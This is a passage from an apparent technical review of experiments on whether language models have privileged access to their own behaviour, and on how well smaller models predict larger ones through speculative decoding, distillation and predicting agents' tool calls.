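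Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 about its own. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, an outside predictor far more capable than Qwen3-8B. Before the weaker claims were removed, the two Qwen models were slightly ahead, by 0.015 and 0.033 respectively.

The training also carried over to questions about hints. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the predictor had to say whether the target's verdict would change without that opinion. Trained Qwen3-8B spotted 82% of the cases in which its verdict would change and wrongly predicted a change in 9% of the others. Opus 4.8 spotted 67% of the changes and wrongly predicted one in 12% of the other cases. On MMLU questions with hints, Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B, perhaps because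 it could often tell whether the target's answer was correct.

However, Opus 4.8 was not trained on the targets, so Qwen3-8B's success might come from its training examples rather than from any special access to itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. For both targets, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own.

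Training may have changed the models, so that each was predicting an earlier version of itself. To address this objection, Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. This kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions.

The result suggests that a small model with enough examples of a target's behaviour can predict that behaviour as well as the target itself or a much stronger third model. But the two models in this comparison are about the same size. Karvonen and colleagues did not train a small model to predict Qwen3.5-397B, so the experiment doesn't show whether the result holds when the target is much more capable than the predictor.

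They also trained the targets to explain their behaviour in their own words, and gave the explanations to five outside predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained targets helped none of the predictors. Explanations from the trained targets helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the prompt and response alone. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and believing them did more harm to strong predictors, whose own predictions were better.

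In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, explanations improved predictions for every target. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues mostly asked for a judgement based on a short list of facts, while Karvonen and colleagues studied unusual behaviours and mistakes in open-ended conversations.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the models had to predict, how similar the outside model was to the target, and what it could see.

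| Experiment | What the model predicts | Closest outside model | What the outside model sees | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Another model from the same developer | The prompt | 13 to 17 points |
| Li and colleagues, hints | The answer without a hint | A different developer's model | The question and hint | 25 points |
| Li and colleagues, features | What a feature responds to | An earlier version of the target | The feature | None |
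| Song and colleagues, grammar | Which sentence is more probable | A copy from a different random start | The two sentences | None |
| Song and colleagues, temperature | The temperature setting | Another leading model | The generated sentence | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | A different developer's model | The prompt and response | None |

The target predicted its own behaviour much better than an outside model did only when it could find the answer by doing a short task itself and the outside model was not a close relative. In the feature and grammar experiments, which did include close relatives, the target did no better than they did. This pattern fits the imitation explanation well.

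The outside model in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment was unrelated to the target, so similarity alone can't explain why the target had no advantage there. One likely reason is that both models could already read the target's response to the original prompt. In the 2024 test, the target's main advantage was in working out what it would say, which helps little when the response is already visible. The target could still try to imagine its response to the edited prompt, but these responses could be up to 500 tokens long, and the claims were about how often a behaviour would appear in 30 of them. Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict single long responses. Because the two tasks differed in both the visibility and the length of the responses, the results don't show which mattered more.

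Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the hint experiment, which used models from the same two families. The advantage may be fragile, or predicting a broad range of behaviour may need more training data, because a model has to learn the target's general habits before any private information becomes useful. The feature experiment gives some reason to doubt the second explanation, although describing features is a much narrower task. The target's advantage there was greatest when data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama 3.1 8B had reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3-8B had reached 35% of its own.

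*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right for access to internal states, where Lindsey's experiment is the main evidence. The case for privileged access in predicting behaviour is weaker, because imitation could explain all the large leads.

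### Separating privileged access from similarity

A better test would repeat the training from the 2024 experiment but include close relatives of the target. The outside models would range from near-copies with a little extra training to smaller models in the same family and unrelated models. Researchers would measure how often each model's own answers match the target's, then train all of them, and the target, on the same examples of the target's behaviour. If prediction accuracy rises steadily with similarity and the target scores about what the trend predicts for a perfect match, similarity explains its advantage. If the target scores clearly higher than that, it has some further advantage that its relatives lack.

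The smaller relatives' results would be the most useful part of this test for anyone who needs a predictor that uses little compute, because they would show how much of the target's advantage in predicting itself a weaker model can share.

Even this test could not establish privileged access in the strictest sense. An exact copy of the target, given the same text, will compute the same activations, so it will predict the target as well as the target predicts itself. The target can outperform its copy only if its internal state contains something that the text does not determine.

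Lindsey's method could create that situation. Researchers could inject the idea of an owl into the target's activations and ask it whether the next animal it names will have an even number of letters. They would put the same question to an exact copy without the injection. The injected idea does not suggest "yes" or "no", so if the target predicted its own behaviour better than the copy predicted the target's, it would have to be using its altered internal state. It might do this by working out which animal it would name, but no outside model could make the same prediction from the text alone.

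## How much of a stronger model's text a smaller model anticipates

Most measurements of how well a weaker model predicts a stronger one come from *speculative decoding*, a method for speeding up a large model's text generation. A small *draft* model guesses the next few tokens, and the large *target* model checks them. Generation is faster when more guesses are right, so engineers have counted the correct ones over millions of tokens. The draft model predicts by imitation, continuing the text itself.

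### Guessing, checking and replacing tokens

Speculative decoding saves time because a language model can check several tokens about as quickly as it can write one. Writing takes a separate run for each token, but when a model reads text that already exists, a single run gives its next-token distribution at every position. One round of the method has four steps:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say five, sampling each from its own distribution *q*.
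2. The target reads all five in one run, which gives its distribution *p* at each position.
3. Starting with the first token, the system keeps each drafted token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). It therefore always keeps a token that the target considers at least as likely as the draft does.
4. At the first rejection, the system throws away the rest of the draft. It samples a replacement using only the amounts by which *p* exceeds *q*, scaled up so that they add to 1. If there was no rejection, it samples one extra token from the target's distribution.

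In the earlier stock-market example, the target gives "rose" a probability of 0.6, "fell" 0.3 and "closed" 0.1, and the draft gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The system keeps "rose" and "fell" whenever the draft proposes them, and keeps "closed" a third of the time. So it keeps a drafted "rose" in 50% of cases, "fell" in 20% and "closed" in 10%. In the remaining 20%, it replaces the drafted word. The target's probability exceeds the draft's by 0.1 for both "rose" and "fell", so each is the replacement half the time. The totals come to 60%, 30% and 10%, which match the target's probabilities, so a poor draft slows the writing but doesn't change how likely each word is.

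The same arithmetic shows why the acceptance rate equals the overlap of the two distributions. The draft proposes *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and the system then keeps it with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). The chance of both is the product, which is the smaller of *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*). Adding this up over the whole vocabulary gives

α = Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) = 1 − TV(*p*, *q*),

where TV is the total variation distance. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, contrast this with a target that always takes its most probable token. In that case the system keeps a drafted token only if it is the target's top choice.

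Near-ties are one reason overlap can stay high while agreement on the top choice falls. Temperature is another, because even a perfect copy of the target, with an α of 1, samples the top token less often at a higher temperature. Meng shows that when the two models have the same top token, their probabilities for it differ by at most 1 − α. A high α therefore keeps the two probabilities close, but both can be low.

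The system discards every token after the first rejection, so it keeps a drafted token only if it also accepts all the earlier ones. If each token has the same independent chance α of being accepted, the system keeps an average of α + α² + α³ + α⁴ + α⁵ tokens from a five-token draft. For α = 0.8, that is 2.7 tokens.

### Small drafts and large targets

*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) paired 10 draft models with 13 target models. The models continued short descriptions of everyday situations from the HellaSwag test. The table gives α for some of the pairs.

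| Target | OPT-125M draft | OPT-2.7B draft | Qwen2.5-0.5B draft | Qwen2.5-1.5B draft | Qwen2.5-3B draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.600 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.576 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.711 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.570 | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.708 | 0.714 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.599 | 0.671 | 0.690 | 0.724 | 0.732 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.521 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
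| OPT-13B | 0.596 | 0.679 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.673 |
| OPT-66B | 0.712 | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.603 | 0.674 | 0.696 | 0.737 | 0.741 |

A draft model with half a billion parameters anticipated about two-thirds of the tokens of Qwen2.5-72B, a model 144 times its size. Making the draft six times larger raised this share, α, by about five points. Making the target five times larger, from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-72B, lowered α by at most about one point with the Qwen2.5 drafts. Similarly, a weaker predictor hurt forecasts of verdicts more than a stronger target did.

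However, the targets differed much less in ability than in size. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog measured ability by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). The three Qwen2.5 drafts ranged from 17.9 to 12.6, but the three Qwen2.5 targets only from 10.3 to 9.5. By this measure, the larger targets hardly widened the capability gap, so the small drop in α is weak evidence of how α would change with a much more capable target.

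For each of the nine Qwen and Llama targets, a linear fit on draft perplexity explained 92% to 97% of the variation in acceptance (α). The target's perplexity had no consistent effect. OPT targets became easier to predict as they improved, while the largest Qwen1.5 target was much harder to predict than the smallest. α still varied widely between targets. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the draft, it ranged from 0.600 for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B to 0.768 for OPT-66B. Something other than perplexity must explain this, perhaps how repetitive or formulaic each target's text is.

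On ordinary prose like this, a draft model's general quality mattered more than whether it came from the target's family. OPT-2.7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B have similar perplexities, and each predicted targets from its own family one to three points better than the other did. For most of the Qwen targets, switching to a Qwen2.5-1.5B or 3B draft gained more than that.

### How firm the acceptance figures are

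Bozorgkhoo and Molybog did not calculate α from the overlap of the distributions. They counted kept tokens at nine draft lengths and looked for the α that best fitted the counts, using the formula

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α),

where γ is the number of drafted tokens per round. This formula includes the extra token that comes from the target, but their description of the counts seems to leave it out. That would matter a lot. With five-token drafts, a true α of 0.80 would come out as about 0.66. The trends in the table are safer than the levels.

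Models from different families also have different *tokenizers*, the software that cuts text into tokens, so they have no common list of tokens on which to compare probabilities. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog had the target write the text, then re-split it with the draft's tokenizer. The cross-family figures therefore describe agreement on the draft's tokens, which are not the ones the target selected from. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, so the comparison of OPT and Qwen drafts is rough.

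The paper also makes a smaller error. One table gives Qwen2.5-32B a perplexity of 9.55 and Qwen2.5-72B a perplexity of 10.11, while another swaps the two values. This doesn't affect the acceptance rates, but it makes the estimated effect of the target model's perplexity slightly less certain.

The acceptance rate also depends on the size of the unit being guessed. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained some models on tokens and others on single bytes, which in English are mostly single letters. With a 200-million-parameter draft and a 1-billion-parameter target, the target accepted 74.1% of tokens and 90.6% of bytes, but the accepted guesses covered about 9.5 bytes of text per run of the target in both cases. The byte model looks like the better predictor only because each guess is smaller. Accepted tokens averaged 3.4 bytes, and at 90.6% per byte, the chance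 of getting 3.4 bytes right in a row is about 72%, close to the rate for tokens.

In the same experiment, a 50-million-parameter draft model had a token acceptance rate of 62.0%, 12 points lower than the larger draft model's. That was enough to cut the kept text by almost half, to 5.1 bytes per run.

### Words at which the reasoning turns

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and engineers had come to believe that draft models predict less accurately as the text grows longer. In October 2026, Meng tested this on all 500 competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the two drafts were the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same DeepSeek series and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size.

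Meng compared the first and second halves of each solution, so that easy problems with short solutions could not distort the result. Acceptance did not decline in the second half. When the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, α rose by 0.010 for the related draft and 0.030 for the other. Between 30% and 45% of this rise came from the greater share of numbers and mathematical symbols in the later parts of a solution. The finding applies to the first 12,000 or so tokens with sampling and the first 8,000 when the models always took the top token, and few solutions ran longer.

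The comparison left out solutions that used the entire 16,384-token limit. In these solutions, all of which were wrong, the target kept rechecking its work without finishing, and the draft's acceptance rate approached 99%. Including them would have made long reasoning look much easier to predict than it is.

Both drafts matched at least 93% of numbers and mathematical symbols, but they did worst on reflection words such as "wait", "however" and "check". When the models always took the top token, the related draft matched the target on 74.7% of these words and the general-purpose draft on 36.7%. With sampling, α on these words was 0.788 for the related draft and 0.444 for the general-purpose draft.

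Two drafts with the same number of parameters therefore differed by a factor of two on the words that steer the reasoning. This strongly supports the similarity view, but it isn't a clean test, because the related draft is probably also better at mathematics. The general-purpose draft is also somewhat related to the target, since DeepSeek made its two models by training Qwen models further, but it lacked training on this style of reasoning. The study covers one target, one set of problems and one random seed.

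### From single tokens to whole answers

A 90% acceptance rate overstates how much of the target's answer the draft could write alone, because the system replaces each missed token with the target's before the draft continues. Without those corrections, the misses compound. If each token matches 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 tokens in a row match is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Even at 99% per token, the chance is only 37%. Real misses cluster at certain words, so unbroken runs are longer than this calculation implies, but a solution of several thousand tokens will still contain many misses.

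Many of these differences are harmless, such as when the draft model writes "let us" where the target wrote "let's". Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *R2R*. They compared 7.6 million tokens written by DeepSeek's R1-32B with R1-1.5B's top choice given the same preceding text. The small model's choice differed for 10.8% of the tokens. At each difference, they had R1-32B finish the sentence once from each model's token, and a third model judged whether the two sentences led the reasoning in different directions.

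| Type of task | Tokens that differed | Tokens that changed the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

So nearly half of the misses affected at least the sentence they occurred in. At a rate of 2.8%, the small model would have taken the reasoning in a different direction at about 140 points in a 5,000-token mathematics solution.

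Fu and colleagues report that when the small model works alone on AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy is 4.8 times lower than the large model's and its final answer differs on 45% of questions. The 45% is probably too low. Even if the large model were always right, the small one would be right on only 21% of questions, so they can share a right answer on at most 21%. To agree on 55%, they would also need to give the same wrong answer on at least 34%, which is very unlikely when answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fu and colleagues probably counted questions that both models failed as agreement.

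Correcting the missed tokens is a better way to test whether they decide the answer. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to spot the tokens at which R1-1.5B was likely to go wrong, and had R1-32B write those tokens instead. The large model wrote about 13% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 4.6 times what the small model achieved alone, close to the large model's level.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found a similar result with a wider gap between the models. They paired Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which had no training in reasoning, with Qwen3-8B. The small model wrote the solution, but Qwen3-8B supplied a single token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed sharply. Replacing about 8% of tokens this way recovered most of the larger model's performance and did better than a version of the small model trained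 in reasoning.

Shen and colleagues also found that words about planning made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of those with the most disagreement, and that disagreement peaked about 5% of the way through a solution. A difference in format may explain some of this early peak, since a reasoning model tends to open in a characteristic way that a base model has never learned. The peak also fits Meng's finding that prediction becomes slightly easier later on.

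Both interventions suggest that a small model can carry out most steps once they have been chosen, and that it mainly fails to anticipate the choices. Missing these choices matters most when predicting where a stronger model's reasoning will end up. An average over all tokens hides these failures because the choices are rare. Meng's reflection words, for instance, made up less than 1% of the text.

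Disagreement between models also helps predict whether the target's answer is right. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) counted the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH-500 on which another Qwen model diverged from it beyond a set threshold. Solutions with no such tokens were correct 97% to 99% of the time, and those with 11 or more only 24% to 29%. Longer solutions tend to contain more of these tokens, but accuracy still fell to about 50% as their share of the solution rose. The pattern was similar whether the other model was smaller (1.5 or 3 billion parameters) or larger (14 or 32 billion). A weaker model therefore anticipates the target best on the problems the target gets right. Hard problems probably cause both the disagreements and the errors, so this doesn't show that the tokens themselves caused the target's errors.

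### Training a draft on the target's output

Apart from the related DeepSeek model, the draft models discussed so far were not specially prepared for their targets. Engineers often train a *drafter* for one particular target. It may have only one or a few layers, and many designs, including the widely used EAGLE-3, also take the target's activations as input. A drafter that uses these activations has information that an outside model cannot get from the text, so its results don't show what an ordinary weaker model could do.

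More training and more capacity help, but with diminishing returns. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding*, trained drafters on up to 100 billion tokens of general text before the usual training on conversations. The average number of kept tokens per round rose from 5.10 without the extra text to 5.13 with 1 billion tokens and 5.43 with 100 billion, and there was little gain after 50 billion. Adding layers helped more. They fitted the formula

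kept tokens = 4.61 + 0.74 log₁₀(number of layers),

under which every doubling of the layers adds about 0.22 tokens. Yan and colleagues call the number of kept tokens the "acceptance rate", but it is a count and not α. Their drafter also proposes several branching continuations at once, which gives it more chances to match the target than a single guess has.

Trained drafters predict the target less well as its output gets longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (Kumar, Sanghavi and Das, 2026) found that the average number of tokens kept per round on MATH-500 fell from 3.7 in the first 10,000 tokens to 1.5 in the last 10,000. With EAGLE-3, the average was about 1.1 after 20,000 tokens on all four tasks plotted. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the target's distribution became more concentrated as the text went on, which should have made it easier to predict, but the probability that EAGLE-3 typically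 gave to the target's top token fell from about 6% to about 0.17%.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the decline to training data, since most drafters learn from sequences of under 2,000 tokens. Two results support this explanation. Meng found no decline in two drafts without that limitation, and Kumar and colleagues increased the number of kept tokens by 41% on average when they kept training the drafter on the target's output while the target was still writing. However, only some responses reach 20,000 tokens, and if those come from harder problems, that could explain part of the original decline. Meng avoided this problem by comparing halves of the same solution, but did not test a trained drafter.

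An ordinary small model can anticipate more of a larger model's text than drafters trained for the task. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B averaged 2.92 kept tokens per round with Qwen3-8B as the target, compared with 1.20 to 2.35 for three trained drafters. Engineers may still prefer a trained drafter because it runs faster.

Meng also tried to correct the misses by further training the related draft on about 10,000 correct solutions. Agreement with the target's top choice on reflection words rose from 64.5% to 70.9% in a test on 100 problems, but the number of tokens produced per round did not improve over all 500. Giving the reflection words extra weight in training lowered agreement on them to 55.1%. Meng suggests that the target's own choice at these words varies a great deal. That can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect copy would have an overlap of 1 however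 random the target was, so the draft's probabilities were still wrong after this training.

The training goal may be part of the problem. Drafters usually learn by minimising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It heavily penalises a drafter for treating a token as nearly impossible when the target might write it. A small drafter cannot copy its target perfectly, and the drafter with the lowest divergence may not have the most overlap with the target. Xia and colleagues trained drafters directly to maximise the number of kept tokens and got longer runs of them than with the usual goal.

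### Copying a teacher and scoring well

*Distillation* trains a small model, the *student*, on the output of a larger one, the *teacher*, usually to make the student better at its tasks. Predicting the teacher is a different goal, because a good predictor has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes too.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students to match their teachers' full next-token distributions, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured how well each student predicted real web text and, separately, the KL divergence between its predictions and its teacher's.

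Students that were larger than their teachers sometimes predicted real text better than the teachers did. With further training on the teachers' output, these students copied their teachers more closely but got worse at predicting real text, until they were about level with the teachers.

In every case that Busbridge and colleagues examined, the divergence between a student of fixed size and its teacher grew as the teacher improved. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher also produced a student that predicted real text less well. This is some of the best evidence for the capability-gap view. The students were trained specifically to match their teachers, and a difference in model family cannot explain the result because all the models had the same design and learned from the same kind of text. In the smallest students, the mismatch was greatest where the teacher was most confident, and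 more training narrowed this mismatch.

The result does not give a figure for α. KL divergence can rise sharply because of a few tokens to which the student assigns almost no probability, while the overlap barely changes. The result is therefore compatible with the small differences between Qwen2.5 targets in Bozorgkhoo and Molybog's table.

Small models also struggle to learn from stronger models' reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long solutions from a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. Another was between solutions from Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

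| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and a weaker teacher, while students with 7 billion parameters or more did better with long solutions and a stronger teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one part long solutions to four parts short, higher than with either kind alone.

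These test scores don't measure how well each student learned to predict its teacher. A student could score badly and still have become a better draft model. The tokens whose ranking changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let", and "wait" is one of the words Meng's drafts most often missed. Small students may therefore learn to write "wait" as their teachers do without learning to find the mistake that should follow it.

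## How often a smaller model predicts an agent's next action

Bai and colleagues timed agents on three sets of tasks and found that web searches, database queries and other tool calls took up 16% to 37% of the total time. Normally the tool cannot start until the agent has finished reasoning and written the call. If a small model guesses the call correctly, the system can run the tool while the agent is still reasoning. Engineers therefore measure how often these guesses are right, much as they count accepted tokens in speculative decoding.

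A wrong guess wastes some computation but doesn't change what the agent does, because the system discards the result. Discarding the result doesn't undo an action such as sending an email, though, so most of these systems run only read-only calls in advance.

### When a guess counts

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to return a kettle and gives a user ID. A small model guesses that the agent will call get_user_details with that ID, and the system runs the call while the agent is still reasoning. A few seconds later, the agent makes the same call, so the guess is a hit and the system already has the customer's profile.

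The profile lists two orders but doesn't show which one included the kettle. The small model guesses get_order_details with the newer order's number, but the agent looks up the older order. Although the small model chose the right tool, its guess is a miss because the order number is wrong, even if the agent looks up the newer order one step later. Finally, the agent calls a tool that registers the return. An accuracy test could still count a correct guess of this call as a hit, but the system could not safely run the call early.

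In most of the experiments below, the predictor sees the agent's real calls and results up to the current step, so a wrong guess doesn't affect later ones. The scores therefore measure single-step prediction and overstate how well a small model could predict a whole task.

### Small predictors and the agent itself

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues compared how well smaller models and the agent itself could predict the agent's next call. The agents were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, and the smaller models came from the same two families. The agents worked on 50 MuSiQue questions, each of which takes several searches to answer, and on 50 of τ-bench's simulated conversations with airline customers. Every predictor had to write the call immediately, without the agent's reasoning for that step. The table shows how often the whole predicted call matched the agent's.

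| Agent | Predictor | MuSiQue | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B (itself) | 25.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | 16.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B (itself) | 27.4% | 44.1% |

Larger predictors did better, and the agent itself did best. This could be because larger models are closer to the agent in capability, or because they are probably also more similar to it. Privileged access isn't needed to explain the agent's lead, because writing its own next call is the same as doing the task.

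Most of the errors occur even without a capability gap. Qwen3-4B failed to predict three-quarters of its own calls on MuSiQue, where predictor and agent were the same model. Across the four combinations of agent and task, the agent made 71% to 80% as many errors predicting its own calls as the smallest predictor made predicting them. Comparing the smallest predictor with a perfect score would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the gap.

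Bai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a larger agent, Qwen3-32B. On τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, Qwen3-4B predicted the agent's exact arguments 59.0% of the time, while Qwen3-32B predicted its own 79.2% of the time. The scores were 16.1% and 29.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions also take several searches, and 5.6% and 10.9% on GAIA.

The two experiments show again that a ratio of parameter counts is a poor measure of the gap. In a larger test by Ji and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B made only 16% as many correct guesses on HotpotQA as the Qwen3-4B agent made about itself. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B made 54% as many as the Qwen3-32B agent, although the agent was seven or eight times larger than the predictor in both cases. Qwen3-0.6B likely did worse because a model of its size often can't write a sensible search, whereas a 4-billion-parameter model usually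 can.

### The right tool with the wrong arguments

On some tasks, Qwen3-32B predicted which tool it would call much more accurately than which arguments it would use. Across five benchmarks, Bai and colleagues found that it predicted the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time and the exact arguments 7.6% to 83.9% of the time. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, it predicted the tool correctly 83.7% of the time and the arguments 38.8% of the time.

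The highest tool scores mean little. The agent had only one tool on HotpotQA, where it scored 99.6%, and two on GAIA, where it scored 98.3%. The lowest score, 74.6%, was on τ²-bench, which has about 30 tools across two kinds of customer service. (The 79.2% for exact arguments on τ²-bench came from a separate run with a different setup, so the two figures can't be compared.)

Free-text arguments are especially hard to match. Ye and colleagues give the example of two searches, "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" and "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list". Both would probably find the same pages, but exact match counts one as a wrong prediction of the other. This makes exact match too strict a measure of how well a small model predicts the agent's next action. None of these experiments reports how many misses were equivalent calls, so it is unknown how much exact match understates the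 small models' accuracy.

The format of the call can matter as much as the choice of model. When Bai and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to guess its next call in its usual format, it named the right tool only 4.5% of the time, although 97% of its guesses were valid calls. It tended to name the tool it would need at the end of the task instead of the next one. The researchers had to switch to another format to get useful predictions.

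A predictor's confidence can show which guesses to trust. On GAIA, Bai and colleagues kept only guesses in which Qwen3-32B gave every part of the tool's name a probability of at least 0.9. This left 23% of the guesses, of which 88% were correct, and discarded no correct ones, so only about a fifth of all the guesses were correct. They define "correct" here as naming the right tool, but that is hard to reconcile with the 98.3% score for tool names, so they may have counted exact calls instead.

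### Predicting a decision without the reasoning behind it

A model that skips its reasoning often chooses a different action, and generally does so more often as a task goes on. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design*, had search agents guess their own next search without reasoning. The guesses matched the searches the agents chose with reasoning about 40% of the time on average. The match rate was 73.4% at the first step, 48.4% at the second and 32.4% at the third, and fell to 11.2% by the sixth. It rose to 32.0% at the seventh, possibly because few tasks lasted that long. The first search usually follows from the question, while later ones depend on how the agent interprets the results.

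Chess gives a cleaner comparison because two different moves are never two wordings of the same action. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5 reason only briefly before predicting moves it had chosen with more time to think. It predicted the move correctly 54.7% of the time with three guesses, 41.3% with two and 31.3% with one.

If the three guesses had been independent and equally accurate, at least one would have matched 68% of the time. The actual rate was lower, as would be expected if the second and third guesses were weaker than the first. But the third guess added more matches than the second, even though the model ranked its guesses by confidence. The test covered five runs of 30 steps, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

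### Training a small model on the agent's actions

The predictors so far had no training on the agent's behaviour. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on the actions that Qwen3-32B, an agent about 50 times its size, took in each situation. They left out the agent's reasoning.

The table shows how often each predictor matched the agent's action exactly on four sets of tasks. In OpenAGI and TaskBench, the agent writes a plan but doesn't run any tools. The τ²-bench tasks used here involve telecom support, and the BFCL tasks are conversations that require several tool calls.

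| Predictor of Qwen3-32B | OpenAGI | TaskBench | τ²-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 12.8% | 25.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 75.0% | 75.2% | 63.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 76.6% | 84.8% | 42.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 97.3% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 91.9% |

The bottom row shows one of several causes of error, the agent's own inconsistency. On τ²-bench, the agent matched its own action only 65.0% of the time, so inconsistency accounts for about 35 points of error. The agent varied even though it always took the most probable token. One probable reason is that the server handles several requests at once, which can slightly change the calculations, and one different token early in the reasoning can lead to a different action. On the other three sets, inconsistency accounts for at most 8 points.

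Skipping the reasoning lowered scores by another 12 to 29 points, depending on the tasks. Replacing the large model with the untrained small one then lowered them by 35 points on τ²-bench and 60 to 64 points on the others.

Training removed most of that last drop, even though it looks like an effect of the capability gap. On τ²-bench, the trained small model scored 63.7%, almost as high as the agent with full reasoning and 21 points above the agent without reasoning. The untrained model's low scores therefore came largely from a lack of training on how this agent acts on these tasks, or on how to write the calls. On TaskBench, for example, the untrained model produced no usable prediction in 38% of rounds.

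The result is strong evidence that a small model can predict a much larger model's actions well on routine tasks. Larger trained predictors did only modestly better. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter predictor with a 4-billion-parameter one increased the number of steps completed per round by 9% to 10% on the planning tasks and 16% on BFCL. The increase was no more than about 2% on τ²-bench, because the smaller predictor had already nearly reached the limit set by the agent's inconsistency.

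Much of what the small model learned was specific to its training tasks. It matched 82.2% of the agent's actions on the 40 OpenAGI test tasks whose action sequences also appeared in the training data, and 64.5% on the other 23. A model trained on TaskBench scored 23.3% on OpenAGI, and one trained on OpenAGI scored 29.6% on TaskBench. The method suits an agent that handles the same kinds of request every day much better than one that faces new problems.

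Xu and colleagues' small model predicted the agent less accurately when it was trained on the benchmarks' correct answers instead of the agent's actions. Its agreement with the agent fell from 75.2% to 69.9% on TaskBench and from 66.7% to 50.5% on BFCL. The training situations also changed, so learning the agent's mistakes and habits may not explain the whole difference.

### Training an agent to predict itself

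Ji and colleagues trained each agent to predict its own next call, starting with a short warm-up on successful runs and examples of the next call. On average over five sets of search and customer-service tasks, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29.1% to 44.1% and Qwen3.5-4B's from 33.2% to 48.9%.

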